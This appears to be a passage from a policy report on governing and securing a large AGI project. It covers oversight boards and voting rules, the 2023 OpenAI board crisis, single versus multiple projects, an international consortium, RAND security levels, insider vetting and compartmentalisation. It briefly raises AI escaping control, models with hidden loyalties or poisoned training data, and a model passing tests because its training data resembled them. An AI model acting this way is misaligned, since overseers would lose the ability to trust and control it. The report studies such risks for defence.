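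Harris and Harris also propose that nobody should query a model alone if it scores high enough on tests of persuasion, because a second person might notice a colleague falling under its influence. They want checks for signs of duress or foreign influence among the people in command, and a way to remove anyone who seems compromised. This power needs its own safeguard, since a corrupt leader could use it to remove honest colleagues.

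Keeping the number of users small helps protect against spies, but it creates the exclusive access that makes a coup easier. It may be better to limit unmonitored use. For example, a legislature's technical staff could run the same model as the project's leaders, inside the same secure building. Fewer people could then use the model unnoticed, even though more would have access. The project would have to vet those staff as thoroughly as its own.

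Harris and Harris want the project to answer to elected representatives, as the armed forces do. Civilian control guards against generals who act on their own, but offers little protection if the civilian leader abuses the system. It can also leave leaders dependent on whoever explains the technology to them. Jay Clayton, who chairs the Super Intelligence Force, has no background in the tech industry, according to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief to lead new White House AI task force* (2026). Harris and Harris want overseers to talk constantly and directly to the researchers, because staff on both sides told them that some companies use policy teams to filter what officials hear.

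### A board with legal power

Hastings-Woodhouse wants Congress to empower a civilian-led board of technical experts. The board would rule on training runs at a new scale of computing and on the use of a finished model inside the project for particular kinds of research. Its members would have the same access to data centres, information and staff as on-site contractors. At several points in a model's development, they would vote on a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

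She compares the board with three American nuclear bodies:

| Body | Who appoints members | Expertise | Binding power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim Committee (1945) | The secretary of war, with the president's approval | No legal requirement; three of the eight members had run wartime science | None |
| Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (created 1988) | The president, with Senate approval; at most three of five from one party | The law requires respected experts in nuclear safety | The Energy Department must give access and answer recommendations, but may reject them |
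| Nuclear Regulatory Commission (began work 1975) | The president, with Senate approval; at most three of five from one party | The founding act sets no qualification | Licenses civilian reactors, makes rules and can order shutdowns |
| Proposed AGI board | A process modelled on the two later bodies | Understanding of catastrophic AI risks | Could forbid training or internal deployment |

The Interim Committee advised on the atomic bomb and the future of nuclear energy. Hastings-Woodhouse criticises it for leaving four leading physicists on an advisory panel instead of making them members. But its members included Vannevar Bush, James Conant and Karl Compton, who all held senior posts in wartime research. On 1 June 1945, the committee recommended using the bomb against Japan as soon as possible and without warning. The member who later objected in writing was Ralph Bard, a Navy official with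 a background in finance. Bush and Conant had helped run the bomb programme, so they were in effect judging their own work. A board for an AI project would need members who are both knowledgeable and independent of it.

A board with the power to give binding orders to a state-run AI project would be unusual. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can give such orders to the companies that run civilian reactors, and in 1987 it shut the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after operators were found asleep on duty. But the board that oversees the government's own nuclear weapons sites can only make recommendations. A state-run AI project would resemble those sites, so Congress would have to give its board a power that it did not give the weapons board.

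Laws protecting the board's independence may also prove weak. In June 2025, President Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, although the law allows removal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Hanson said he was given no cause. If a president can replace board members because of their votes, the board cannot restrain the president, though it can still restrain everyone else in the project.

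Choosing the experts is difficult because AI researchers disagree so much. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a survey of 111 AI experts in which most had not heard of basic ideas about catastrophic risk, and those who had were more worried. She would look for people who know these risks well, for example at independent testing organisations. That is reasonable, but it may fill the board with people who share the same assumptions. She also suggests considering people with experience of testing weapons or aircraft, who might ask different questions.

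Hastings-Woodhouse's board would judge technical safety and leave strategy to others, so that it did not become too powerful itself. A model that reliably obeyed a president's order to spy on opponents might therefore pass every technical test. Some other body, such as a court or a committee of Congress, would need the power to forbid that use. Hastings-Woodhouse places the wider problem of concentrated power outside the scope of her paper.

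### How many votes should approval need?

Hastings-Woodhouse suggests requiring a simple majority for decisions that are easy to reverse, such as adopting a new testing method, and a larger majority for deploying a new model internally or resuming training after a pause.

Take a board of five and suppose that each member wrongly judges a system one time in five. Under a simple majority, the board approves an unsafe system if at least three members are wrong:

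10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ ≈ 5.8%

It blocks a safe system just as often. If approval needs four votes, an unsafe system passes only when at least four members are wrong, which happens 0.7% of the time. But two mistaken members can then block a safe system, which happens 26.3% of the time.

Requiring four votes instead of three therefore prevents about five wrong approvals per 100 unsafe systems but causes about 20 more wrong refusals per 100 safe ones. If one system in ten is unsafe, the change is worthwhile when a wrong approval does more than 36 times as much harm as a wrong refusal. Many people would put the ratio far higher for a model that might escape control, but if the vote is on a change to a reporting form, the delay would probably do more harm than the wrong approvals it prevented.

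Members will not judge independently if they read the same briefing, trained in the same field or fear the same president. Suppose that in 30% of cases all five reach the same verdict for the same reason, and that this shared verdict is wrong 20% of the time. In the other 70% of cases, they judge independently, as before.

| Result | Three votes, independent | Four votes, independent | Three votes, partly correlated | Four votes, partly correlated |
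|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Approves an unsafe system | 5.8% | 0.7% | 10.1% | 6.5% |
| Blocks a safe system | 5.8% | 26.3% | 10.1% | 24.4% |

The four-vote rule previously let through less than one-eighth as many unsafe systems as a simple majority, but now it lets through nearly two-thirds as many. Even requiring all five votes would only reduce wrong approvals to 6.0%, because the members make the remaining mistakes together. A board could do more by commissioning a second analysis from people who have not seen the first.

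Repeated votes also make an unsafe system more likely to be approved. If a team resubmits the same unsafe system five times and independent members judge it afresh each time, the chance that a simple majority approves it at least once rises to about 26%. Under the four-vote rule, the chance is about 3%. The board should require new evidence before it votes on a system again.

### When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive

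Voting rules matter only if people act on the result. In November 2023, the directors of the non-profit that controlled OpenAI had the legal power to dismiss its chief executive. On 17 November they removed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them.

Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI and supplied its computers, offered jobs to Altman and any colleagues who wanted to join him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, including Ilya Sutskever, a director who had supported Altman's dismissal. Many employees also stood to gain from a planned sale of their shares, which the crisis had put in doubt. Within five days, OpenAI had agreed to bring Altman back, and three of the four directors who had removed him lost their seats.

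The directors had given the staff little explanation, and they may have lacked information themselves. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said in 2024 that the board had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter. A law firm reviewed the decision for the new board and found that the previous board had acted within its authority, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. It also found that worries about the safety of OpenAI's products had not prompted the decision, so the episode did not test whether a board could stop a dangerous model. It did show that legal authority may give a board little power when the staff and the supplier of computers both side with the person dismissed.

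The OpenAI staff's threat to leave protected a leader, whereas refusal in Moscow had stopped several leaders. If AI systems had done most of OpenAI's research, the employees' letter would have mattered less and Microsoft's control of the computers would have mattered even more. A board for a state-scale project needs some practical control of its own. For example, the people who administer the software that blocks unapproved training runs could report to the board.

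OpenAI has since changed its governance. It set up a safety and security committee in May 2024. Altman was an original member but left the committee that September. In October 2025, the for-profit business became a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares and Microsoft about 27%. The foundation kept the power to appoint and remove the corporation's directors.

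Commitments to the attorneys general of Delaware and California require the corporation's directors to put its mission ahead of shareholders' interests on safety and security questions, and allow the safety committee to halt a model's release. These are stronger formal protections than OpenAI had in 2023. But when OpenAI restructured, nearly all the foundation's directors also sat on the corporation's board, so they were largely overseeing themselves. A former researcher had earlier told Harris and Harris that the post-crisis board's function was to "pretend to oversee the company", although some current employees disagreed.

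### One project or several?

Rival projects might restrain a project's leaders if no board can reliably do so. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, drew the opposite conclusion in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expects the leading laboratories to merge in practice under government direction, and argues that only government can keep out foreign spies and provide a sane chain of command.

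Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) tentatively concludes that such a merger would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. Forethought is a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar worked on both this analysis and the coup report, so the agreement between the two publications should not count as independent support.

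Competition gives Western companies a reason to neglect safety, and a merger would remove that competition. But teams inside one project can also compete, and regulation might restrain separate companies without a merger. Rivals also sometimes improve safety by examining each other's systems or publishing safety research to look more responsible.

Pooling American chips would have an uncertain effect on the race with China. It could lengthen the American lead, which would let the United States slow down when its models became dangerous. China might respond by combining its own projects, stealing more or blockading Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. Using the lead to pause might also be politically hard if leaders had justified the American project as a way to beat China.

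A single project would have fewer systems to secure and better access to government help. Forethought notes that it could also attract more serious attacks, and that a very large project would have more staff and buildings to defend. Critics reply that a thief need only breach the weakest of several projects, and that each extra project adds people who know its secrets. Because a merged project might reach a dangerous capability sooner, it would be fairer to compare how well each arrangement could protect a model of the same capability than to compare them in the same year.

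More projects also mean more chances for someone to build a dangerous system. If each project independently has a 5% chance of building one, and one such system is enough for a catastrophe, five projects together carry a risk of almost 23%. Critics think Forethought gave this argument too little weight.

The calculation assumes, among other things, that the five projects fail independently. If they all use the same flawed alignment method, they will tend to fail together and the total risk will be lower. Other projects might also help contain one bad system. A single project could train several dangerous models, and it might take more risk with each because nobody outside could expose its mistakes. In this example, one project is no longer safer than five if its own risk rises above 23%.

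The clearest argument against a merger is that it could concentrate power. With a single project, fewer outsiders would be able to find a secret loyalty, and the project would have less reason to sell access to its best models. It would also probably work more closely with the president. Legal checks could replace some of the lost competition, but Forethought asks what would make the project obey them once it had enormous power.

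That conclusion depends on how likely AI is to escape human control. The paper puts the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, lower than many people in the field do. Someone who puts it at 40% may accept more concentrated power in return for fewer projects and more time. Critics add that a single project would depend heavily on the competence of whoever the president appointed to run it.

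Forethought suggests compromises between the two extremes. A central project could carry out only the initial training and safety tests, then share models slightly behind the best with competing companies, which would adapt and sell them. Access to the project's safety results would also help these companies notice abuses. Alternatively, companies could remain separate but need a central body's approval to train much more capable AI.

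### Sharing command between countries

An international project would divide command among governments. William MacAskill's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, 2026) proposes one modelled on Intelsat, a satellite consortium founded in 1964. MacAskill tentatively prefers this to an American government project, regulated companies or a project led by the United Nations, though he expects many of the details in his proposal to be wrong.

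The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would stop training advanced models outside the project, which would hire one or more companies to do the work. Other countries could join, and those that merely agreed not to compete would receive some of the profits and access to AI services.

Votes would be divided by ownership share. The United States would hold 52% and could make most decisions alone, which MacAskill thinks is necessary to persuade it to join. The other founders would together hold 15%, countries that followed the rules would hold 10%, and later investors could hold up to 23%. Major decisions, such as releasing a model or choosing the values it is trained to follow, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

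Companies could buy shares but not votes, so the effect of this rule depends on whether non-voting shares count. If companies bought the full 23% and only voting shares counted, the American share would rise to 52 out of 77, or 67.5%, giving the United States the required two-thirds without any ally. It would still need five of the other eight founders in their separate vote, but MacAskill's draft treaty omits that requirement, which any real agreement would need to include.

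He also proposes physical limits on the United States. Half of the computers would be abroad, all founders would have access to kill switches at the data centres, and the key to the encrypted weights would be split so that unlocking them took at least two-thirds of the founders. These measures would protect smaller countries better than a promise alone, but the split key protects only the stored file. The weights are already unlocked while the model is running, so the other founders would have to use the kill switch to stop a government that seized a data centre.

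Each government with a switch could also use it to sabotage the project, and spies would have nine governments to target. Bureaucracy could slow the project enough for a less careful rival to overtake it. MacAskill acknowledges these risks, but thinks democratic governments would insist on checks against each other because each would fear losing power. That is plausible at the start, when the United States still needs its partners' money, chips and researchers. Once it had AGI, it might need those partners much less, so the switches and split keys would have to be working before then.

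## Protecting model weights and research from theft

The split keys and kill switches in MacAskill's plan work only while the partners control every copy of the model, because someone who steals a copy can run it without the partners' votes.

### What a thief could take

Model weights are the most immediately useful thing to steal. According to the research agenda *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a thief can run the model and remove its safeguards, many of which are in the weights themselves.

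Stolen algorithmic secrets can help a thief build better models for years, even though they don't include a model itself. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power language models needed to reach a given performance about every eight months. That is almost a threefold gain each year without any extra chips. A thief still needs computers and skilled engineers to exploit such secrets, so they are usually worth more to a rival state than to a criminal gang.

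A project's code contains many of the same secrets in working form, and its hardware designs show how to train models on a large scale. Training also needs protection from tampering. A hostile state might alter the training data to give the model a hidden flaw, without stealing anything.

The defences depend on the attacker. Criminals mostly want money and will often move on to an easier target. Insiders already have passwords and know where things are stored. A leading state service can use hackers, recruit insiders and work through suppliers at the same time, and keep doing so for years.

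### RAND's five security levels

Most discussion of this problem uses a scale from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the research organisation RAND (2024) that draws on interviews with more than 30 specialists from AI companies, government and the security industry. The scale has five security levels (SL1 to SL5), each defined by the attacker it should stop. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

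| Level | Attacker it should stop | Main measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who try targets at random | Multifactor login, software updates, access logs |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights only on servers, managed encryption keys, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Few authorised users, interfaces that resist copying, an insider-threat programme, two independent layers of security |
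| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state services | Hardware limits on outgoing data, protection of weights in use, vetting of investors, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervision of everyone with access, strict limits on suppliers, eight independent layers |

A system at SL1 to SL4 can "likely" stop the attackers that its level is meant to stop, while at SL5, the highest level, one could only plausibly claim that the system stops most of them. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that doing so would probably take help from the national security community.

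The specialists largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. The levels are therefore a common vocabulary based on expert judgement, not measured probabilities.

### Where developers stand

Developers' public security commitments fall well short of SL5. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, found that some developers had committed to protecting their weights from criminal syndicates and insiders, which is roughly SL3, while others had made no public security commitments.

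In Anthropic's policy, the wording of the ASL-3 security standard limits which attackers it covers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an independent assessment, quotes the list. It includes criminal groups, corporate spies and employees, but only those state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. In May 2025, Anthropic also excluded employees who have, or can request, access to the systems that process the weights, who are the insiders best placed to steal them. Anthropic said it expected to need a standard that would stop states. It rewrote the policy in February 2026, so these terms describe its earlier position.

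Google DeepMind's 2025 framework recommends that the whole industry adopt security in line with SL2 on RAND's scale for models that could give serious help with cyberattacks, and SL4 for a model that could fully automate AI research. A company can publish such recommendations without having built the security they describe.

Work on SL5 has so far produced drafts and designs. The most detailed comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025. It wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to do so. Its draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, years to work and up to $1 billion. Senior security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed, although their listing in the acknowledgements does not imply that they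 endorse all of it.

Other groups are working on parts of the problem. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes a design for buildings that only run finished models, with links that can physically carry data in only one direction. In July, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a draft of *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026). *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by Nevo, the lead author of RAND's scale, proposes a national effort to reach the scale's top level.

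### Keeping the weights inside

Keeping fewer copies of model weights makes them easier to protect, because a project cannot guard copies it has forgotten about. In *Security*, a talk given in May 2025, one of the task force's leaders said that developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' own computers, though she expected this to become rarer. The task force's draft would keep the weights in "weight enclaves", small isolated networks that each occupy a single building.

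RAND's specialists disagreed sharply about how many people should have access to model weights. Some insisted on a few dozen at most, while others thought such a large reduction was unnecessary or unworkable.

**Narrow interfaces.** The number of authorised users matters less if they cannot copy the weights. Most researchers need to query the model, adjust its training or measure its behaviour, and they can do all of this through software that gives them no direct access to the weights. Thiergart and colleagues would allow only tested and digitally signed code inside an enclave and ban interactive programming there. Researchers could still test new code in confined environments elsewhere on the secure network.

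A hardware limit on outgoing data can protect the weights even if a thief has beaten every other safeguard. A model with one trillion parameters, each stored as one byte, takes up about 1 terabyte, or 1,000 gigabytes. If the equipment at the edge of the enclave lets out no more than 1 gigabyte a day, stealing a full copy takes about 1,000 days, by which time the model will probably be obsolete.

A compressed version of the model that used half a byte per parameter would take only 500 days to steal. If ten sites held the model and each had its own 1-gigabyte allowance, the original file would take only 100 days. The project should therefore base the limit on the smallest useful version of the model and apply it to all sites combined.

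An output limit also has to leave room for legitimate work. Models write in tokens, short pieces of text that take up about four bytes each, so a limit of 1 gigabyte a day allows 250 million tokens. That gives each of 1,000 researchers 250,000 tokens a day, more than anyone can read but perhaps too few for AI agents that write code around the clock. A public service that produced a trillion tokens a day would send out 4 terabytes of text, four times the size of the model, so such a limit could not protect the model. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the method works only if the model is much larger than the outputs people need. RAND's specialists were divided here too. Some called output limits extremely useful, while others said they were ineffective and would badly disrupt legitimate work.

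Confidential computing helps protect the weights while the model is running, when split keys no longer protect them. The AI chip uses a built-in key to prove that it is genuine and running approved software, and only then receives the key that decrypts the weights. It decrypts the weights in memory that the rest of the computer cannot read, then encrypts the results before releasing them. An administrator who controls the computer should therefore see only encrypted data.

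RAND's specialists overwhelmingly agreed in 2024 that confidential computing was the right next step, though it was not ready for production use. Two years later, Thiergart and colleagues still found gaps. Memory isolation on Nvidia's Blackwell chips depends partly on the host computer's processor, and the manufacturers' security promises exclude physical attacks.

### Ideas are harder to guard

None of these four measures does much to protect an algorithmic secret. A researcher can explain one in ten minutes. A written explanation might run to 1,500 words, or about 9 kilobytes, which a limit of 1 gigabyte a day would let through in under a second. She could also explain it in person, without using the network. In *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, the think tank IAPS contrasts such secrets with model weights, since nobody can memorise or recite a terabyte of weights.

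Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore propose a parallel scale of five levels for algorithmic secrets, based on a workshop and follow-up interviews with 20 specialists. These measures add to those for the weights, and most of them limit what each person knows. A project could choose different levels for the two, such as level four for its weights and level two for its algorithmic secrets, if it thought the weights were the more likely target. Complexity does not always protect the most valuable ideas, since the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, is simple enough to describe over the phone.

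### Suppliers, buildings and stray signals

A project has to trust equipment that it did not make. Thiergart and colleagues recommend that it keep an inventory of suppliers and test a sample of AI chips before accepting a delivery, for instance to confirm that the chips reject unsigned code. Traffic between buildings would pass through two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one device would not expose it.

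Training data is also part of the supply chain, so the draft proposes holding all outside data in a separate area until software has screened it, with people checking whatever the software flags. But it acknowledges that the best available screening is not good enough against a sophisticated attacker.

The inventory should also include contractors, because a firm can know the right measures without having put them in place. Irregular's chief technology officer contributed to the task force's draft, but in the same year Irregular's own test environment let models reach the internet.

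For the building's interior, Thiergart and colleagues borrow from the rules for rooms that hold America's most sensitive intelligence. Windows would normally be ruled out, and all wireless devices would be banned. Interlocking doors would stop anyone from following a colleague in, and at least two people with security clearance would have to be present at all times.

Electronic equipment gives off faint signals that can reveal what it is processing, so the cabinets that hold the weights would have to weaken those signals by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their power. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* finds that standards for ordinary data centres rarely require adequate controls of this kind. It also warns that monitoring tools built for office networks may not handle the volume of data in an AI data centre.

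### What thieves are known to have taken

As of December 2025, nobody had publicly confirmed a theft of model weights, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. There had been leaks, however. Meta shared its LLaMA model with approved researchers in early 2023, and someone soon posted it online. In January 2024, the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its customers had leaked an older model, which Mistral, like Meta, could not get back.

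Harris and Harris claim, based on unnamed sources, that laboratories have been penetrated and weights stolen. The lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence against these claims, because many of the national security specialists RAND interviewed said that the public never hears of the vast majority of major state operations they know about.

In early 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and stole details of its technology from staff discussions. OpenAI told its employees but not the public or the FBI, because it believed the hacker was a private individual with no link to a foreign government.

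The best-documented case is Linwei Ding, a Chinese national who joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. From May 2022, he spent about a year copying confidential files to a personal account. The files described Google's AI chips, networking equipment and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. Meanwhile, he discussed becoming chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up, Rongshu, and then founded his own, Zhisuan. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that he told Google about neither. While he was in China, an intern used his identity card to make it look as if he was at the office.

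In January 2026, a jury convicted Ding, a former Google engineer, on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. According to The Indian Express' *Ex-Google engineer convicted in US for stealing AI secrets for Chinese company* (2026), the jury found that he had taken more than 2,000 pages. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions because prosecutors had not proved that, when Ding copied the files, he knew or intended that this would benefit the Chinese government.

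The trade-secret convictions stood. On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, above the standard range of zero to six months, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. In October, the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities linked to him, according to Hess (2026), in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is appealing.

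The case concerned designs and software rather than weights, and 2,000 pages would fall well below any practical limit on outgoing data. A software-enforced ban on copying files to personal accounts might have stopped him, as might a door that required more than a card to open.

### Vetting staff

Thiergart and colleagues propose sorting every job into five tiers by how close it comes to the weights and the systems that protect them. Everyone would complete a detailed disclosure form modelled on the one the US government uses for security clearances. People in tiers four and five would also be interviewed, and the employer would question their references. Staff in tiers three to five would report foreign contacts, those in tiers four and five would also give notice of travel, and those in tier five would also accept restrictions on their next job. Staff would be rescreened every 18 months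 in the lowest tier and every 13 months in the highest.

A private employer cannot search intelligence files, so it could miss a recruit whom a foreign intelligence service is already paying. A government-run project would have an advantage in vetting. The task force leaves open whether private vetting can ever be adequate against a leading state.

Vetting people only when they join would also miss those who become a risk later. The NIST guidance quoted in the draft says that some insider crimes follow a pattern of grievances and conflicts with colleagues. But a project that treats every complaint as a warning sign will frighten people who have found a real safety problem.

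### Should nationality or family ties count?

The case for considering employees' foreign ties is that spies can use them as leverage. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires citizens and organisations to support intelligence work. An employee whose parents live in China may face threats that an equally loyal colleague without family there does not. China has also recruited researchers abroad through talent programmes, and Ding applied to one in Shanghai.

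A project that turned away everyone who took their first degree in China would lose much of its best potential staff, and some of them would go to work for its rivals. The think tank MacroPolo studied the researchers behind leading AI papers from 2022 and found that, among those working at American institutions, 38% had taken their first degree in China and 37% in the United States.

People also object that such a rule punishes individuals for where they were born. US law generally forbids employers to discriminate by national origin, though it makes an exception for jobs where a statute or presidential order sets security requirements. Such a rule would also miss some spies, such as Kevin Mallory, an American former CIA officer with heavy debts who received a 20-year sentence in 2019 for passing secrets to China.

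The US Justice Department's China Initiative shows how efforts to prevent theft can go wrong. It began in November 2018 to fight economic espionage, and its successes included the conviction of Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer who tried to steal aircraft engine technology. But many cases were against academics accused of failing to disclose Chinese funding or posts. *MIT Technology Review* counted 77 cases in 2021 and found that only 19 included a charge under the Economic Espionage Act. Nearly 90% of the defendants were of Chinese heritage. About a quarter of defendants had been convicted by then, although some cases were still open. Prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, a year after arresting him.

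The US Department of Justice ended its China Initiative in February 2022. It found no evidence that bias had driven the prosecutions, but accepted that the programme had created a harmful perception that it applied a lower standard when prosecuting people with ties to China. In a survey of about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent in the United States, published in 2023, roughly six in ten said they had thought about leaving the country. Worried scientists may have been more likely to respond, so the true share could be lower.

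Suppose a project has 1,000 staff, 400 of them with family in China, and that four of those 400 and one of the other 600 would help a foreign intelligence service. The rate in the first group is six times as high. A ban on staff with family in China would exclude 396 innocent people along with the four who would spy, and would miss the fifth. These figures are invented, but for any plausible rate of spying, almost everyone excluded by such a ban would be innocent.

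Federal clearance rules are more careful. Investigators treat relatives abroad as one factor in judging the whole person, and ask how much pressure a foreign government could put on that individual. A project could add a confidential way to report threats against relatives, and promise to help, so that staff did not have to choose between their families and their jobs. These intensive checks seem justified and affordable for the few dozen people who look after the weights. They are much harder to justify for the hundreds who need to know algorithmic secrets, so the project may have to accept more risk for those secrets.

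### What security costs in research speed

The lower security levels are cheap because they consist mostly of ordinary good practice. From SL4 upwards, RAND expects much greater sacrifices of convenience and productivity. At SL5, staff could not connect an outside device to the isolated network even to fix a critical fault. Specialists' estimates of the cost of such measures varied widely.

Protecting ideas will probably slow research more than protecting weights, because it restricts conversations as well as computer use. At the top two levels, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues envisage isolated offices and limits on remote work, travel and communication. A researcher stuck on a problem might not be allowed to ask a colleague who has already solved it.

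Companies increasingly want to spread training over several data centres, but the task force's draft would require large transfers between enclaves to travel on encrypted disks. Thiergart and colleagues admit that this could make such training infeasible.

Whether security is worth a loss of speed depends partly on the size of a project's lead and how much the security reduces the chance of theft. Suppose a project leads its rival by 12 months and security slows its research by a fifth. After a year it has done 9.6 months' work, so its lead has shrunk by 2.4 months. If a theft would wipe out the whole lead, the security is worthwhile on speed alone when it cuts the chance of such a theft by more than 20 percentage points. With a lead of only three months, the threshold rises to 80 points.

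A project in a close race will therefore be tempted to skimp on security, and its engineers may be right that the measures take more time than they save. But a thief could remove a dangerous model's safeguards and use it to cause harm, most of which would fall on people outside the project. A larger lead would not reduce that harm, so leaders who judge security only by its effect on the race will invest too little in it.

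## How compartments and secrecy affect safety

When a project restricts what its staff know, they can notice fewer mistakes. This drawback is easy to overlook because a leak causes a scandal, while nobody hears about the error an excluded colleague would have caught.

### How compartments work

Compartmentalisation means giving people only the information they need for their work. A security clearance shows that the project trusts someone, but they must also have a "need to know" before they can see a particular secret. The project enforces this with access lists, which name who may open a file or enter a room, and with separate teams that do not discuss their work with each other. A spy in one team then gets only that team's secrets, and investigators have fewer suspects after a leak.

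Suppose a safety analysis contains a serious error, and each reader has a 2% chance of spotting it and a 0.1% chance of leaking the document. With 200 readers, the chance that somebody finds the error is about 98%, and the chance of a leak is about 18%. With 20 readers, the chance of a leak falls to 2%, but the chance of finding the error falls to 33%. A project can improve its chance of finding the error by choosing its 20 best reviewers, although they may well be the people who wrote the analysis.

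Extra readers do not help if the evidence is split between teams. For example, one team might test whether a model behaves well while another prepares its training data. If that data happens to include tasks that closely resemble the tests, the model could score well and the testers could report that it is safe. Either team could find the mistake in minutes by reading the other's files, but neither is allowed to. With ten isolated teams, this could happen between any of 45 pairs.

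An AI model with access to every team's files could look for such mismatches without any person seeing everything. But anyone who gained control of the model could read every compartment's files, and the teams might be trying to establish whether that same model is reliable.

### The Manhattan Project's rules

When President Franklin Roosevelt authorised the bomb programme in March 1942, he asked for "absolute secrecy". The historian Alex Wellerstein writes in *Documents from Restricted Data* that officials came to treat this as an order to hide even that a secret project existed.

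General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, allowed workers to know only what they needed for their jobs. Nobody could travel between sites without his permission, according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation. Most participants were labourers, and Oak Ridge National Laboratory says most participants had no idea what their work was for.

Groves wanted to put the scientists at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, in uniform, but dropped the plan when many objected. The laboratory's director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, insisted that they be free to talk to each other, and in return accepted tight controls on contact with the outside world. The Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security* sets out the rules he had made by June 1943. People could read a document if it would help them work more effectively or keep secrets more easily. Group leaders could release particular facts, and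 division leaders could recommend wider access for anyone with a clearance. The rules did not restrict conversation, but included advice to think before speaking.

Oppenheimer also held a weekly colloquium about the laboratory's work. Groves complained that it revealed too much about the whole project, and they compromised by admitting scientists but not technicians. Groves still banned talk of production schedules and of engineering details at Oak Ridge and the project's Chicago laboratory, although Los Alamos needed that information. Yet Ben Diven, a Los Alamos veteran, recalled in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Innovation Through Teamwork* that Oppenheimer insisted everything could be discussed at the colloquium.

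Access lists also failed when they became inconvenient. In *Los Alamos From Below*, the physicist Richard Feynman describes returning after the war for papers that the library kept in a vault under armed guard. The colleague who decided which documents to declassify had tired of walking there, so he kept a copy of every document in nine filing cabinets in his own offices. Feynman guessed the combination, the first six digits of the mathematical constant *e*, which opened all nine. An AI project will also have people who must read across compartments, and it should give them a secure way to do so before they resort to insecure shortcuts.

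### The danger at Oak Ridge

The plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, separated uranium-235, the kind needed for a bomb, from the much more common uranium-238. Their staff kept mismeasuring the uranium-235, so Emilio Segrè, a Los Alamos physicist, asked to visit. The Army at first refused because it wanted to keep Los Alamos's knowledge in one place. When Segrè finally went, he saw workers wheeling along a large container of uranium solution and learned that they planned to handle the purified material in the same way. He asked whether the purified material would explode, which they had not considered.

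A chain reaction can start when enough uranium-235 is close together. The Army knew roughly how much a bomb needed and was sure that the plant would never hold that much. But water slows neutrons, and slow neutrons split uranium-235 far more readily, so a chain reaction in a solution needs perhaps a hundredth as much. Such a reaction would probably have released a burst of radiation that could kill the people nearby. The Army knew the quantities, the plant's staff knew that the uranium was in water, and physicists at Los Alamos knew how water affected neutrons, but secrecy rules had kept them from putting these facts together.

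Oppenheimer sent Feynman to Oak Ridge in April 1944, where a colonel wanted him to give the staff safety rules without explaining the physics. Feynman thought that people could not follow such rules unless they understood them. As Oppenheimer had instructed, he told the colonel that Los Alamos could not accept responsibility for the plant's safety unless the staff were given the explanation, and the colonel agreed. Feynman had already seen how a simple rule might fail. Segrè had noticed boxes of uranium piled up in one room but missed more boxes on the other side of the wall, and neutrons pass through walls. Once the engineers understood how neutrons behaved, they began doing their own calculations and redesigning the plants.

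Feynman, who liked a good story, told this one from memory about thirty years later. In *Feynman's War*, the historian Peter Galison (1998) cites wartime records that confirm the visit and the danger. On 25 April 1944, Feynman told officers that no more than 350 grams of uranium enriched to 50% could safely be kept in water without cadmium to absorb neutrons. The evidence for the quarrel over secrecy comes mainly from his own account.

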